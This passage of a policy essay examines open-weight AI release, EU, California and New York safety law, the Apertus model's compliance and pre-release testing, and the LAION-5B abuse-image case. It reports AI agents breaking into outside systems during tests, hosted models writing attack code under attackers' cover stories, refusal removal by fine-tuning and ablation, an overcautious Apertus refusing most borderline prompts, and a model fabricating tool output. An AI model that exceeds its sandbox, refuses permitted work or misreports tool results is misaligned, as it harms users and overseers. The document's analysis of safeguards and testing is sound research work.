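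Courts can make developers pay for harm after it has occurred. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. A large company is worth suing because it can pay substantial damages. Few lawyers would have the same incentive to sue a university project that gives its model away, even if someone had used the model to cause similar harm.

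The press also concentrates on the companies that most people use. Tan and colleagues counted about 170,000 monthly downloads for Ai2's Olmo 3 7B in January 2026, while Meta's popular Llama model had about 35 times as many. A model with fewer users will tend to produce fewer accidents and complaints, so journalists will have less reason to investigate it. This focus makes sense when harm grows with the number of users, but it works badly for rare, severe misuse, which a single person with one download could cause.

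Small public projects face less commercial pressure, but they also miss much of the scrutiny that comes with it. Full openness partly compensates, because any researcher can examine the model without permission. But someone still has to choose to spend months on a little-used model, and most researchers will learn more and attract more attention by testing Claude or ChatGPT. A funder that wants comparable scrutiny of a public model may have to pay outsiders to look for its faults and let them publish what they find.

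## What safety law asks of each kind of developer

Small public projects rarely attract outside scrutiny. Regulators could provide some, but the main AI safety laws exclude most of these projects because of their size, not their ownership. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers based on the computing power they use for training, their revenue, or whether they put a model on the market.

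### The European duties

The AI Act applies to any "provider", meaning a company, public authority or other body that develops a model and places it on the EU market, even for free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a first upload to a public download site as placing a model on the market. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, so one university could be legally responsible for models that all 20 members of OpenEuroLLM helped to build.

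The Act requires the supply to be "in the course of a commercial activity". A university might argue that giving away research isn't commercial, but the Apertus team hasn't made that argument. In its filing, the team gives 14 July 2026 as the date it placed version 1.5 on the EU market.

Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission raised this threshold after a consultation because a lower one would have covered models that academic groups and nonprofits had trained purely for research. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, however much computing its training used, so Te Hiku Media's transcription models are probably excluded.

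The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text on general-purpose models, gives their providers four main duties:

- Write technical documentation, including how they tested the model and what they found, and give it to regulators on request.
- Give companies that build on the model the information they need.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including website owners' opt-outs.
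- Publish a summary of the training data.

Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

Much heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to be in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model adversarially, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can contest the classification by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in this class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

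### Where Apertus stands

Under the guidelines, developers of models that use all their parameters on every token can estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

The first Apertus 70B therefore took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Xu and colleagues report that version 1.5 continued training the same model on about 2 trillion more tokens, which adds 8.4 × 10^23. The total is about 7.1 × 10^24, or 71% of the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission allows an error of up to 30% of the reported estimate, and a total 30% higher would still be just below the threshold, at 9.3 × 10^24. Post-training also counts but should add comparatively little.

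Developers can also calculate compute from hardware use, by multiplying chip time by the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The first Apertus used about 6 million GPU hours. If the chips' peak speed was 989 trillion operations per second, the figure the Commission uses in one example, a total of 6.3 × 10^24 operations would mean that they ran at about 30% of their peak. If the team had assumed 50%, as the Commission does in its examples, it would have calculated 1.07 × 10^25 operations and apparently crossed the threshold. A developer this close to the threshold therefore needs to measure that share carefully.

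The compute total accumulates over a model's life, so the Swiss team can't reset it by giving an update a new version number. Another 6.8 trillion tokens, a little over three times the last update, would take Apertus 70B past the 10^25 threshold. Experiments that only inform staff don't count, and neither do evaluations, so more testing doesn't bring a developer closer to the threshold.

For now, the team must have a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and cooperate with the Commission. If it qualifies for the Act's open-source exemption, it doesn't have to write technical documentation, provide information to companies that build on Apertus or appoint an EU representative. It may also skip all the systemic-risk duties. The Act's rules for model providers therefore don't require the team to run any safety tests on Apertus before release, so its tests on copies with the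 refusals removed were voluntary.

### Where the exemptions end

The open-source exemption covers a model if anyone may use, change and redistribute it for free and its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. The developer can keep the training data secret but must publish a summary of it. A company can use this exemption as easily as a university can. The exemption ends if the model becomes a systemic risk.

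A developer also loses the open-source exemption if its licence is too restrictive. Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or if, like Meta's Llama licences, it requires special permission above a certain number of users. A qualifying licence can include proportionate safety restrictions and identity checks.

Apertus may be a borderline case because people who download it from its main site must provide contact details and accept a usage policy. The Commission treats requiring personal data as a form of payment unless the data serves only the model's security. Xu and colleagues explain that the team uses these requirements to record consent to the policy and to send updates to organisations that run the model. These purposes seem close enough to security to qualify for the exception, but the guidelines leave this unclear. If they didn't qualify, the team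 would need an EU representative, and its public summary doesn't list one.

The Act has two exemptions for research, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. The first covers models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Apertus doesn't fit because its makers want businesses to build products on it. EleutherAI's Pythia models, trained for researchers to study, come closer. The second covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Companies developing products can use it too, but it excludes "testing in real world conditions".

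These rules could put a cautious university at a disadvantage. If it restricts a model to researchers, it loses the open-source exemption and has to rely on the narrower one for pure research. It would keep the open-source exemption by letting anyone use the model for any purpose, even though that makes misuse easier.

Developers who adapt someone else's model mostly have no duties under these rules. The Commission normally treats them as providers only if their modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means training on about 5 trillion more, whereas a national-language project might add 100 billion. Yet Qi, Zeng and colleagues broke a model's safeguards by training it on just ten examples. A threshold based on computation therefore misses the changes that most need a new safety test.

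### What the Apertus team did

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) follows the EU's template. It lists the main datasets, gives a total of 17 trillion text tokens and links to a full inventory. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, gave the summary 54% for transparency and 61% for usefulness in its assessment, *Apertus v1.5* (2026). The summary got full marks for its account of public datasets but about 2% for transparency about scraped data, because it states that the team used crawlers but gives no details about them. Researchers can fill much of this gap by examining the published data, but that would be much harder for a newspaper trying to find out whether a crawler visited its site.

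The copyright duty requires developers to respect opt-outs. Most developers check for these only when a crawler first collects a page, if they check at all. *Apertus v1 Technical Report* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Swiss team applied later opt-outs to older copies. The team checked the January 2025 crawler instructions of the million English and million non-English websites that supplied the most text. If a site blocked AI crawlers by then, they removed its text from every crawl since 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones.

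The method has gaps. The team kept text from sites whose instructions weren't available. It also used the same January 2025 list for version 1.5, whose newest data dates from April 2026, so a site that opted out in mid-2025 may still have older pages in the training data. Images were harder to check because some collections record only where an image was hosted, not the page it appeared on, so the team couldn't look up the page owner's wishes. For one large collection that did keep page addresses, Xu and colleagues chose to remove only known opt-outs. They calculated that this would discard 2% of the collection, while accepting only sites on their list would discard 96%.

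The team also published a document on the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The document covers some of the code's paperwork, but according to the team's public summary, it has not signed the code. The main administrative benefit of signing is that the Commission concentrates on checking whether the company or university follows the code. Developers that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way and may receive more requests for information.

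### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. These developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual gross revenues above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use of their models (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*).

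The California law has no exemption for open weights or universities. Ai2's revenue is too low for the heavier duties to apply, even if it trained a model large enough for the law to cover. Those duties might apply to a big research university, since tuition, grants and hospitals can bring in billions of dollars a year.

The RAISE bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for their largest models. It exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were "engaging in academic research". The governor signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's thresholds but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. A university exemption matters more under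 a revenue test like California's than under a spending test, because a university can have a large income without spending much of it on AI.

| Rules | Training computation | Other test | Apertus 70B, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Above 10^23 | On the EU market | Covered, with partial exemption for open source |
| EU, systemic risk | Above 10^25, or designated | On the EU market | 71% of threshold |
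| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the full duties | 7% of threshold |
| New York, RAISE as amended | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | 7% of threshold |

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models itself, order a model off the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Every developer with a turnover below €500 million therefore faces the same maximum fine of €15 million, which would be 40% of OpenEuroLLM's three-year budget.

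Compliance with the simplest duty, publishing a summary of training data, was poor at first. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or the latest models from the French company Mistral. The approaching deadline seems to have helped. Researchers at Trinity had earlier counted 46 models without a summary, and the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) put the number at 20 in early August. In Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, the researchers who graded the summaries describe open-source developers as the most transparent. Many of these developers already publish their data, so they have less to hide.

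The Commission's most serious inquiries concern commercial labs. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both companies' AI agents broke into outside systems during tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month.

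Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research before release. A security test of an unreleased model looks like the "testing" that the exemption covers. The exemption excludes real-world testing, but that may not help the Commission much, because the exclusion seems to have been written for planned trials, and these agents were supposed to stay in isolated environments.

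The arguments on the other side are stronger. The exemption covers only work before release, so it can't easily cover tests of a model already on sale. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main pretraining run, and providers of systemic-risk models should manage risks from then on. The guidelines also treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product. Pistillo, of the safety research organisation Apollo Research, adds that the Act covers AI systems a developer puts into service for its own use in the EU. On his reading, internal systems are exempt only if their sole purpose is scientific research, though earlier testing probably remains outside the Act. But this argument may not apply to a lab whose staff use the system only in California.

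A broad research exemption would probably benefit companies more than universities, because commercial labs have more capable models and can keep them in-house for a long time. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

### Small projects or unexamined weights

Supporters of the European exemptions can point out that these rules spare small teams paperwork for models that pose little risk. Apertus, for example, is far less capable than the leading models, and its developers already publish more than regulators would ask for. A team might improve safety more by spending money on testing than on a lawyer or an EU representative. The Act's own justification is that open releases support research and are already highly transparent.

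That justification is much weaker for models whose weights alone are open. The waived documentation includes the testing process and results, which nobody can learn from the weights. A company could publish a capable model, keep its data secret, never show that it had tested the model for misuse, and still owe regulators less documentation than a university that restricted its model to researchers.

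Training computation is also an increasingly poor guide to capability. A developer can train a small model to imitate a much stronger one, and the guidelines don't count the computation that went into the stronger model. Newer designs also need less computation because they use only some of their parameters for each token. The largest K2 Horizon model, for example, uses about 23 billion of its 375 billion. If the same formula counts only those 23 billion, MBZUAI could train the model on about 72 trillion tokens before reaching the 10^25 threshold. The Commission can designate such models individually or change the threshold, but it first has to notice the problem, and the exemption removes some of the documents that would help.

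The exemption makes sense for fully open models of modest ability, but it is too lenient on developers who release capable models and publish little besides the weights. The EU could make it conditional on publishing the results of a few misuse tests, including tests on a copy of the model with its refusals removed. This condition would be far less burdensome than the systemic-risk duties, and the Apertus team has already done much of the work it would require.

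## What is released and what can be withdrawn

A developer can only test for dangers it has thought of. If someone discovers another one after release, what the developer can do depends mainly on whether the model runs on the developer's servers or on other people's computers.

### Hosted models

A company that hosts its own model can monitor use and close accounts. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic noticed hackers using its coding agent against about thirty organisations, including companies and government agencies. Anthropic believed the hackers worked for the Chinese state. Over ten days, it traced the operation, closed accounts as it found them and warned the targets.

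A hosted model is also easy to replace. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon complained that it flattered them excessively. OpenAI restored the earlier version within days, without users having to install anything.

Hosting also lets a company give some users more help than others. *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes OpenAI's plans for models that could write working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or help substantially with stealthy break-ins. According to The National CIO Review's *High-Capability AI Models Prompt New Cybersecurity Protocols*, OpenAI combines monitoring and limits on access with "trusted access" programmes for people who defend computer systems. A developer can't distinguish between users this way with a downloadable model, because everyone who has the weights has all the model's abilities.

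These controls only work if the company recognises misuse in time. The hackers Anthropic stopped had already got into a few of their targets. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes another attack that used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The attacker's prompts were often vague and unskilled, but framed so that the model would cooperate. Claude found exposed services, wrote the attack code and collected the data. Hosting a model gives a company a chance to catch attackers, but an attacker with a good cover story can still get past its controls.

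### Downloadable models

A developer that publishes weights gives up nearly all of this control. If it finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version and delete the old one from its own page, but anyone who has the old version can go on using it, and people who want to exploit the fault are the least likely to update.

In return, users gain some independence from the developer. A hospital can test one version and keep using it, without sending patients' data to another company. With a fully open model, researchers can also look for the causes of odd behaviour in the training data. Apertus 1.5, for example, sometimes claims that another company made it, particularly in less widely used languages. Xu and colleagues checked the post-training data and found nothing that taught the model another company's identity. They have not established the cause, but suspect that the model learned this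 from text generated by other models, either on the web or in published reasoning examples. Anyone can search the same data to check their finding, which would be impossible with a hosted model or with weights alone.

Reproducing a model is much harder than inspecting it. The additional pretraining that turned the 8-billion-parameter Apertus into version 1.5 took about 225,000 GPU hours, or $450,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. The same step for the 70-billion-parameter model took about 1.5 million hours, or $3 million. Few outsiders will spend that much to check a result. They are more likely to repeat a single stage of post-training, starting from one of the checkpoints that the Swiss team published for each stage.

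### Apertus's middle course

The Apertus team publishes its weights but tries to stay in touch with the people who download them, partly by asking them on the download page to give contact details and agree to its usage policy (Swiss AI Initiative, *Apertus v1.5 8B*). The same conditions apply to the checkpoints from the earlier stages of post-training.

The contact details are probably the most useful part of this arrangement. If someone discovered a serious flaw, the team could write to the organisations that run Apertus about it and point them to a corrected version. But the team can't make anyone install that version, and it has no way to contact people who got the model from someone else.

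The usage policy is easier to avoid. Apertus is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone pass on copies. In *Apertus*, a discussion of the first version on the Open Source Initiative's forum, a participant pointed out that people who receive a redistributed copy must follow the licence but need not accept the policy. A developer who made a text-only conversion, *Apertus 1.5 8B*, chose to copy the Swiss team's conditions but approves every request automatically, which creates a record of who agreed to the policy but doesn't screen anyone.

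Swissinfo reported that Apertus had been downloaded more than four million times by September 2026, a year after its launch. The number of users is probably much lower, because automated systems often download the same model repeatedly. Even so, its developers could not recall that many copies by email.

Personal data raises a similar problem. For the first version of Apertus, the Swiss AI Initiative planned to collect people's deletion requests in a file that operators could use to filter the data out of the model's answers. It strongly advised operators to download this file every six months, although it had not yet provided one. A hosted service could apply such a filter for all its users at once, but each operator of Apertus has to remember to install it.

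When a developer publishes weights, much of its control passes to whoever runs the model for others. Current AI, an organisation that promotes public-interest AI, used Apertus to build a chatbot, Alpha Chat. It runs the service with its partners, so they can monitor it and correct its faults. According to Petersen, in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*, EPFL, one of the universities behind Apertus, neither operates the chatbot nor manages its users' data. People who use Alpha Chat can therefore get some of the protection of a hosted service, but someone who wants to misuse Apertus can download it and run it on their own hardware.

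### Measuring openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering the resources that went into a model, the model itself and its use after release. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14 each.

The fall in the average exaggerates how much companies changed, because the researchers also made several indicators harder to satisfy. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies were also less willing to take part. According to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

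Scores varied widely among companies with open-weight flagship models. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Together, the five averaged about 50, compared with 35 for the eight closed companies. With so few companies, a single score can change the average considerably, and without IBM the open-weight average would be about 39. The type of customer may matter more than whether a company publishes weights. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the resources behind their models.

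The index covers only companies, so it can't show whether non-commercial developers are more transparent. Apertus and Olmo would presumably score well on training data, because their developers publish it. They might score worse on use after release, because developers of downloadable models can't see most of it. Companies that host their models can see much more of this use but disclose little.

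The European Open Source AI Index includes non-commercial developers. It assesses models on 14 criteria, including whether outsiders can get the data, weights and training code, how well the developer has documented them, and whether the licences are open. As of August 2026 it listed 123 models or model families, apparently ordered from most to least open. Many models probably tie, so exact positions mean little, but the broad pattern is informative.

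| Developer | Score in the 2025 transparency index | Model in the European list | Position out of 123 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | Not covered | Apertus 1.0 | 2 |
| Ai2 | Not covered | Olmo 3 | 4 |
| IBM | 95 | Granite | 71 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Jamba | 87 |
| Alibaba | 26 | Qwen | 118 |
| xAI | 14 | Grok 2 | 122 |

IBM's results differ so much because a company can earn points in the first index by describing its data, but has to release the data to do well in the second. A good description may be enough for a customer who wants to know what a supplier did, but a researcher who wants to check that description needs the data.

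Non-commercial developers hold most of the top places in the European Open Source AI Index, but ownership doesn't determine the result. Two companies ranked high, Hugging Face fifth with SmolLM and AMD eleventh with Instella, while the Falcon models from Abu Dhabi's government research institute came 84th. According to the index's *Apertus* page, the first Apertus fell short in its September 2025 assessment because it lacked a paper, an easily installed package and a free hosted version, not because the Swiss team had withheld any data or code.

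Neither index measures whether a model or its data is safe. A developer could publish everything and earn top marks even if its release was harmful, as LAION's was.

### LAION-5B

LAION, a German nonprofit started by volunteers, released the LAION-5B dataset in March 2022. It contained 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption taken from the page where the image appeared. LAION distributed only the links and captions, so people training models had to download the images themselves. Stability AI and its partners used parts of the dataset to train Stable Diffusion, one of the first widely used image generators.

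A person would need 185 years to look through the whole collection at one image per second, so LAION relied on software. It used one program to remove images that didn't match their captions, and others to tag sexual images and try to detect any that involved minors. LAION left most of the tagged images in the dataset so that users could decide what to filter out, and advised against using the dataset for finished products. In 2021, the researcher Abeba Birhane and two colleagues had already reported finding pornography and images of rape in LAION's previous, smaller dataset.

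In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B for images of child sexual abuse. He used LAION's tags to find the images most likely to be explicit, and sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. This let him search without looking at the images. He also checked for images that closely resembled the matches. He found 3,226 suspected cases, and child protection organisations and other outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. He considered this a serious undercount, because many links no longer worked and PhotoDNA can match only images that investigators have already catalogued.

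LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, shortly before Thiel published his findings. While it was offline, Human Rights Watch found a different problem. It examined less than 0.0001% of the dataset and found links to 170 personal photos of Brazilian children. The families had probably expected few people to see the photos. In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations and Stanford.

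By then the original had been public for 21 months. Anyone who had downloaded the images in bulk might still have the illegal ones. LAION published information that people could use to clean their copies, but couldn't make them use it. Models trained on the images had spread too. Thiel had recommended that websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked added safeguards. Runway, which had released version 1.5, didn't remove it from Hugging Face until August 2024, and other people still had copies.

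Thiel could do this search because LAION had published its links and tags. Outsiders can't search the image collections of companies such as Midjourney in the same way, so they don't know whether those collections contain fewer abuse images than LAION's dataset did.

But LAION released the dataset before anyone had screened it adequately. Microsoft had developed PhotoDNA, a tool for detecting copies of known abuse images, in 2009, and child protection organisations already kept lists of such images. A volunteer group might have struggled to get access to these resources, but LAION managed it after the scandal and could have delayed the release to do it first. It could also have let a few trusted auditors search the dataset before release, which would have kept most of the benefit of openness while mistakes could still be corrected.

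Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on the datasets' creators to curate and filter the images and audio for Apertus 1.5, a fully open model. This is understandable for a small team, but a mistake by one of those creators could end up in Apertus.

### Does open release make AI safer?

In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 AI experts in San Francisco for the Columbia Convening, a meeting on how openness could improve safety. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report the results and argue that open models allow independent scrutiny, let people fix problems without waiting for the original developer, and give more cultures a say in what counts as harmful. They also point out that some standard measures of a safety filter's performance require the probabilities behind a model's answers, which many hosted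 services don't reveal.

Supporters of open release rely partly on a comparison with security software. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has argued that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who can often get such tools anyway. The comparison works best for AI that finds flaws in software, since defenders can use the model to find flaws and then fix them. It is much weaker for fraud or biological weapons, because neither human gullibility nor the human immune system can be fixed quickly.

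Several participants came from Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and other organisations that release open models, so they had an interest in the conclusion. But François and colleagues admit that the tools needed for their approach are incomplete. There are too few safety tests for images and for languages other than English, and defences are weak against attackers who hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Hosted models usually come with safety filters, whereas a company that downloads a model often has to assemble its own from tools that don't work well together. Open release therefore lets other people fix safety problems but provides little assurance that they will do so.

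Lawfare's cybersecurity case against open models is that routine hacking no longer needs a leading model, and that safeguards on open-weight models are ineffective and easy to remove. It argues that the attacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could now achieve the same degree of automation with Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 on a private computer. The attack used hosted models, so it isn't evidence that attackers already prefer open ones, but no company could stop someone running Qwen at home by closing their account.

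On 24 November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre reported its first confirmed cases of attacks carried out with the help of AI agents (*Cyberattacks involving AI agents*). The victims included operators of critical infrastructure, and the attackers got into the victims' systems in every case known to the centre.

Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* draws the opposite conclusion from the same trend. It argues that if only a few rich organisations have powerful AI, most defenders will be at a disadvantage against attackers, and that open models would give a small hospital or local government similar tools. This argument is strongest for organisations that can't get into a commercial lab's trusted access programme or aren't allowed to send their data abroad. But those organisations also need staff who can use the tools and repair the flaws, and an attacker needs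 to find only one flaw they missed.

In *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web*, Ibrahim (October 2026) wrote that Apertus could help defend against faster and more autonomous attacks, but that criminals could exploit the same abilities. Apertus probably adds little to the danger at present, because its developers did not train it to work as an agent and criminals can download a more capable Qwen model just as easily. Defenders can download Qwen too, so the main advantage of Apertus for them is that they can check how its developers trained it.

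Whether to release a model's weights therefore depends heavily on what is already available. Open-weight models are catching up in cybersecurity. According to the investment firm Greenfield Growth, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that selected open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on its tests, down from six to ten months for much of 2025. The gap was wider on some of the hardest tasks.

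A developer can publish a model's weights later if it keeps them private now, but it can't withdraw weights it has already published. For a model with new and dangerous abilities, it therefore seems better to offer a hosted service first, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if the risks prove manageable. This would delay outside research, though the developer could give selected researchers the weights in the meantime. Many non-commercial developers also couldn't afford the computers to run the service or the staff to monitor it.

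The makers of Apertus have had much of this benefit without effort of their own. Companies had offered models of similar ability for about two years before the first Apertus appeared, which gave others time to discover how criminals might use such models. Public developers will lose this advantage if they catch up with the leading labs.

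## Safety work before a model is released

A developer that publishes weights has to do most of its safety work before release, because it can't correct other people's copies afterwards. Xu and colleagues describe this work for Apertus 1.5 in enough detail for readers to follow it from the training data to the release decision.

### What Apertus learns to refuse

The Swiss team first masks personal information in the pretraining text and removes toxic documents, using filters that cover several languages. Filtering this early has an advantage over training a model to refuse requests later, because someone who disables the refusals still can't extract information that was never in the training data. However, Xu and colleagues list no filters for hazardous scientific knowledge, and they chose not to lower the models' scores on WMDP, a test of such knowledge, because it overlaps with general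 ability.

The team left the filtering of images and audio to the datasets' creators. It did block downloads from addresses on security blacklists, but only to protect the supercomputing centre's network after internet providers had blacklisted one of the centre's shared addresses. Xu and colleagues state that this was not a comprehensive scan for sexual or violent content.

Refusals make up only about 0.4% of the examples that the Swiss public model imitates in post-training. Most come from a safety dataset by Nvidia. The team found that this dataset included refusals of harmless questions and a few answers that helped with dangerous ones. It therefore had an open-weight OpenAI model write new answers and an Alibaba model check them, so the public model learned many of its refusals from two large companies' models.

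In one experiment, the team showed the model its instruction data five times towards the end of pretraining. Benchmark scores improved, but safety got worse because there were so few examples of refusals that the model learned them too closely to apply them well to new requests. The team went back to using less of this data in pretraining and left most of the safety training to the later stages.

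In the training stage that uses pairs of better and worse answers, Apertus wrote the answers itself and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B rated only how helpful each one was. Even so, the share of borderline prompts that the smaller Apertus refused rose from 8% to 79%. Some of those prompts should be refused, so the increase is more informative than the final rate. The Qwen model may have rated refusals highly whenever a question looked suspicious. If so, Apertus got much of its caution from Alibaba's model rather than from anything the Swiss team wrote. Xu and colleagues list the excess caution as a limitation and have not yet found a way to reduce it without weakening safety.

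### Training on a published charter

The team did write the charter of values, which it first published with Apertus 1.0. For version 1.5, the team used it directly in training, in four steps:

- Apertus answers one of 8,354 prompts on sensitive subjects.
- A Qwen model reads the answer together with the charter and writes feedback on how the answer could follow the charter more closely.
- The training program adds this feedback to the original prompt and calculates how likely Apertus would now be to write each word of its answer.
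- The program adjusts Apertus so that it gives similar probabilities without seeing the feedback.

If the feedback called an answer preachy, for example, the preachy words would become less likely the next time.

The whole stage took two hours on 128 chips, or 256 of the project's allocation of 9 million GPU hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $500. The team also tried having Apertus criticise its own answers. This improved agreement with the charter (a 73% win rate against 67%) but lowered mathematics performance by about 3%. The team kept the Qwen model, a small choice that put mathematics ahead of the charter.

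The team released the 70-billion-parameter model without this stage because it seemed to damage the model's mathematical ability in early trials. After the release, the team found the real cause: the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, had different settings in two stages. With the settings corrected, training was stable but raised agreement with the charter by only 2.4%.

Leaving this stage out of the larger model's training probably did little harm. Without it, the larger model scored 72% on agreement with the charter, higher than the 67% the smaller model scored with it. In the smaller model, the helpfulness stage had already raised the score from 34% to 57%. The score is a win rate between competing answers, so it may partly reflect better writing rather than agreement with the charter.

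Publishing the charter is still useful because a hospital or government office that disagrees with one of its principles can see what to change and retrain the model, since the training recipe is also public. When a developer doesn't disclose its training aims, users can only guess what it intended when the model refuses a request.

### Testing copies without refusals

Xu and colleagues argue that most safety standards and regulations deal with deployed products, such as a chatbot whose operator can filter requests. Apertus is a model for others to build on, so its developers also have to test what it could do once someone has removed its refusals. Average scores are also a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model, because it can refuse nearly every harmful request on a benchmark and still give one person what they need for a serious crime. The team therefore lets a single risk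 block a release if it is both likely and severe.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also calls for release standards specific to open-weight models. It warns of a two-tier system in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny and equally capable open-weight ones get very little.

The Swiss team let only three safety benchmarks influence the alignment stages: WMDP, BBQ (which measures social bias) and ToxiGen (which tests whether a model recognises hateful statements). It held back the others, including HarmBench, as a check. If developers keep adjusting a model until it does well on a test, the score becomes a worse predictor of how the model will handle requests that aren't on the test.

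The team then tested every release candidate by hand. It also made copies with the refusals removed, by finding and deleting the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. With the original candidates, testers played malicious users who pretended to have an innocent interest and spread their questions over several conversations. They worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, choosing Serbian because it has less training data and a different alphabet.

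| Subject | What the testers tried | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | To get instructions for making one at home | Realistic-looking but incomplete recipes, with nothing beyond what the web offers |
| Hacking | To use the model in attacks | Limited help, well below other common open-weight models |
| Child sexual abuse | Requests based on Swiss Supreme Court cases | Refusals in line with similar open-weight models |
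| Influence operations | Fake profiles, posts and short articles in less-used languages | Free online detectors could still identify the text |
| Health | Questions that took a harmful claim for granted | Warnings in every language except Serbian |
| Defamation | Questions about a lawsuit that never happened | Almost always rejected, except in Serbian |

The weapons test considered only a moderately skilled person working at home, which ruled out making biological weapons (they need special equipment) and nuclear ones. Xu and colleagues consider such tests important for frontier models but not a main concern for a medium-sized one, which is a reasonable view today.

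I find the test for influence operations less convincing. Few people run a social media post through a detector before believing it, so a propagandist could persuade people with text that any detector would flag.

The Serbian results are more worrying because the testers tried only five languages, while Apertus's training text covers more than 1,000. Refusals of weapons requests were also weaker in Serbian. If safety training carries over badly to languages with less data, Apertus probably gives bad advice in many other languages that nobody has tested by hand.

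In several cases, the team decided not to block the release partly because other open-weight models were as bad or worse. This reasoning makes some sense for any single model, but if every developer follows it, each careless release makes the next one easier to justify.

Outsiders can't check exactly what level of danger would stop a release, because the team keeps the criteria for its manual tests secret in case they help criminals. It offers its review of the tests on request. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but the team could publish the danger threshold without revealing much.

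Three outside bodies also tested the models before release. The security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland examined hacking, the Cyber-Defence Campus overall risk, and Spiez Laboratory chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. The last two belong to the Swiss defence department, so one part of the state was checking another's work. However, few private evaluators know as much about chemical weapons as Spiez. Another 15 organisations tested whether the models were ready for use. One of them, OnPrem.ai, traced a fault that let the larger model call a tool for information and then fabricate the tool's output.

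Finally, the team compared its tests with two standard lists of AI risks, from the US standards agency NIST and the industry group MLCommons. It had run out of time to finish testing how the model behaves as a companion, and it hadn't specifically tested financial, legal or electoral advice. It left its manual tests on suicide and self-harm out of the results because it couldn't be sure they measured the right thing. Few developers publish a list of what they failed to test, and a hospital or school can use this one to see which tests it should run itself.

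### Olmo's public tests

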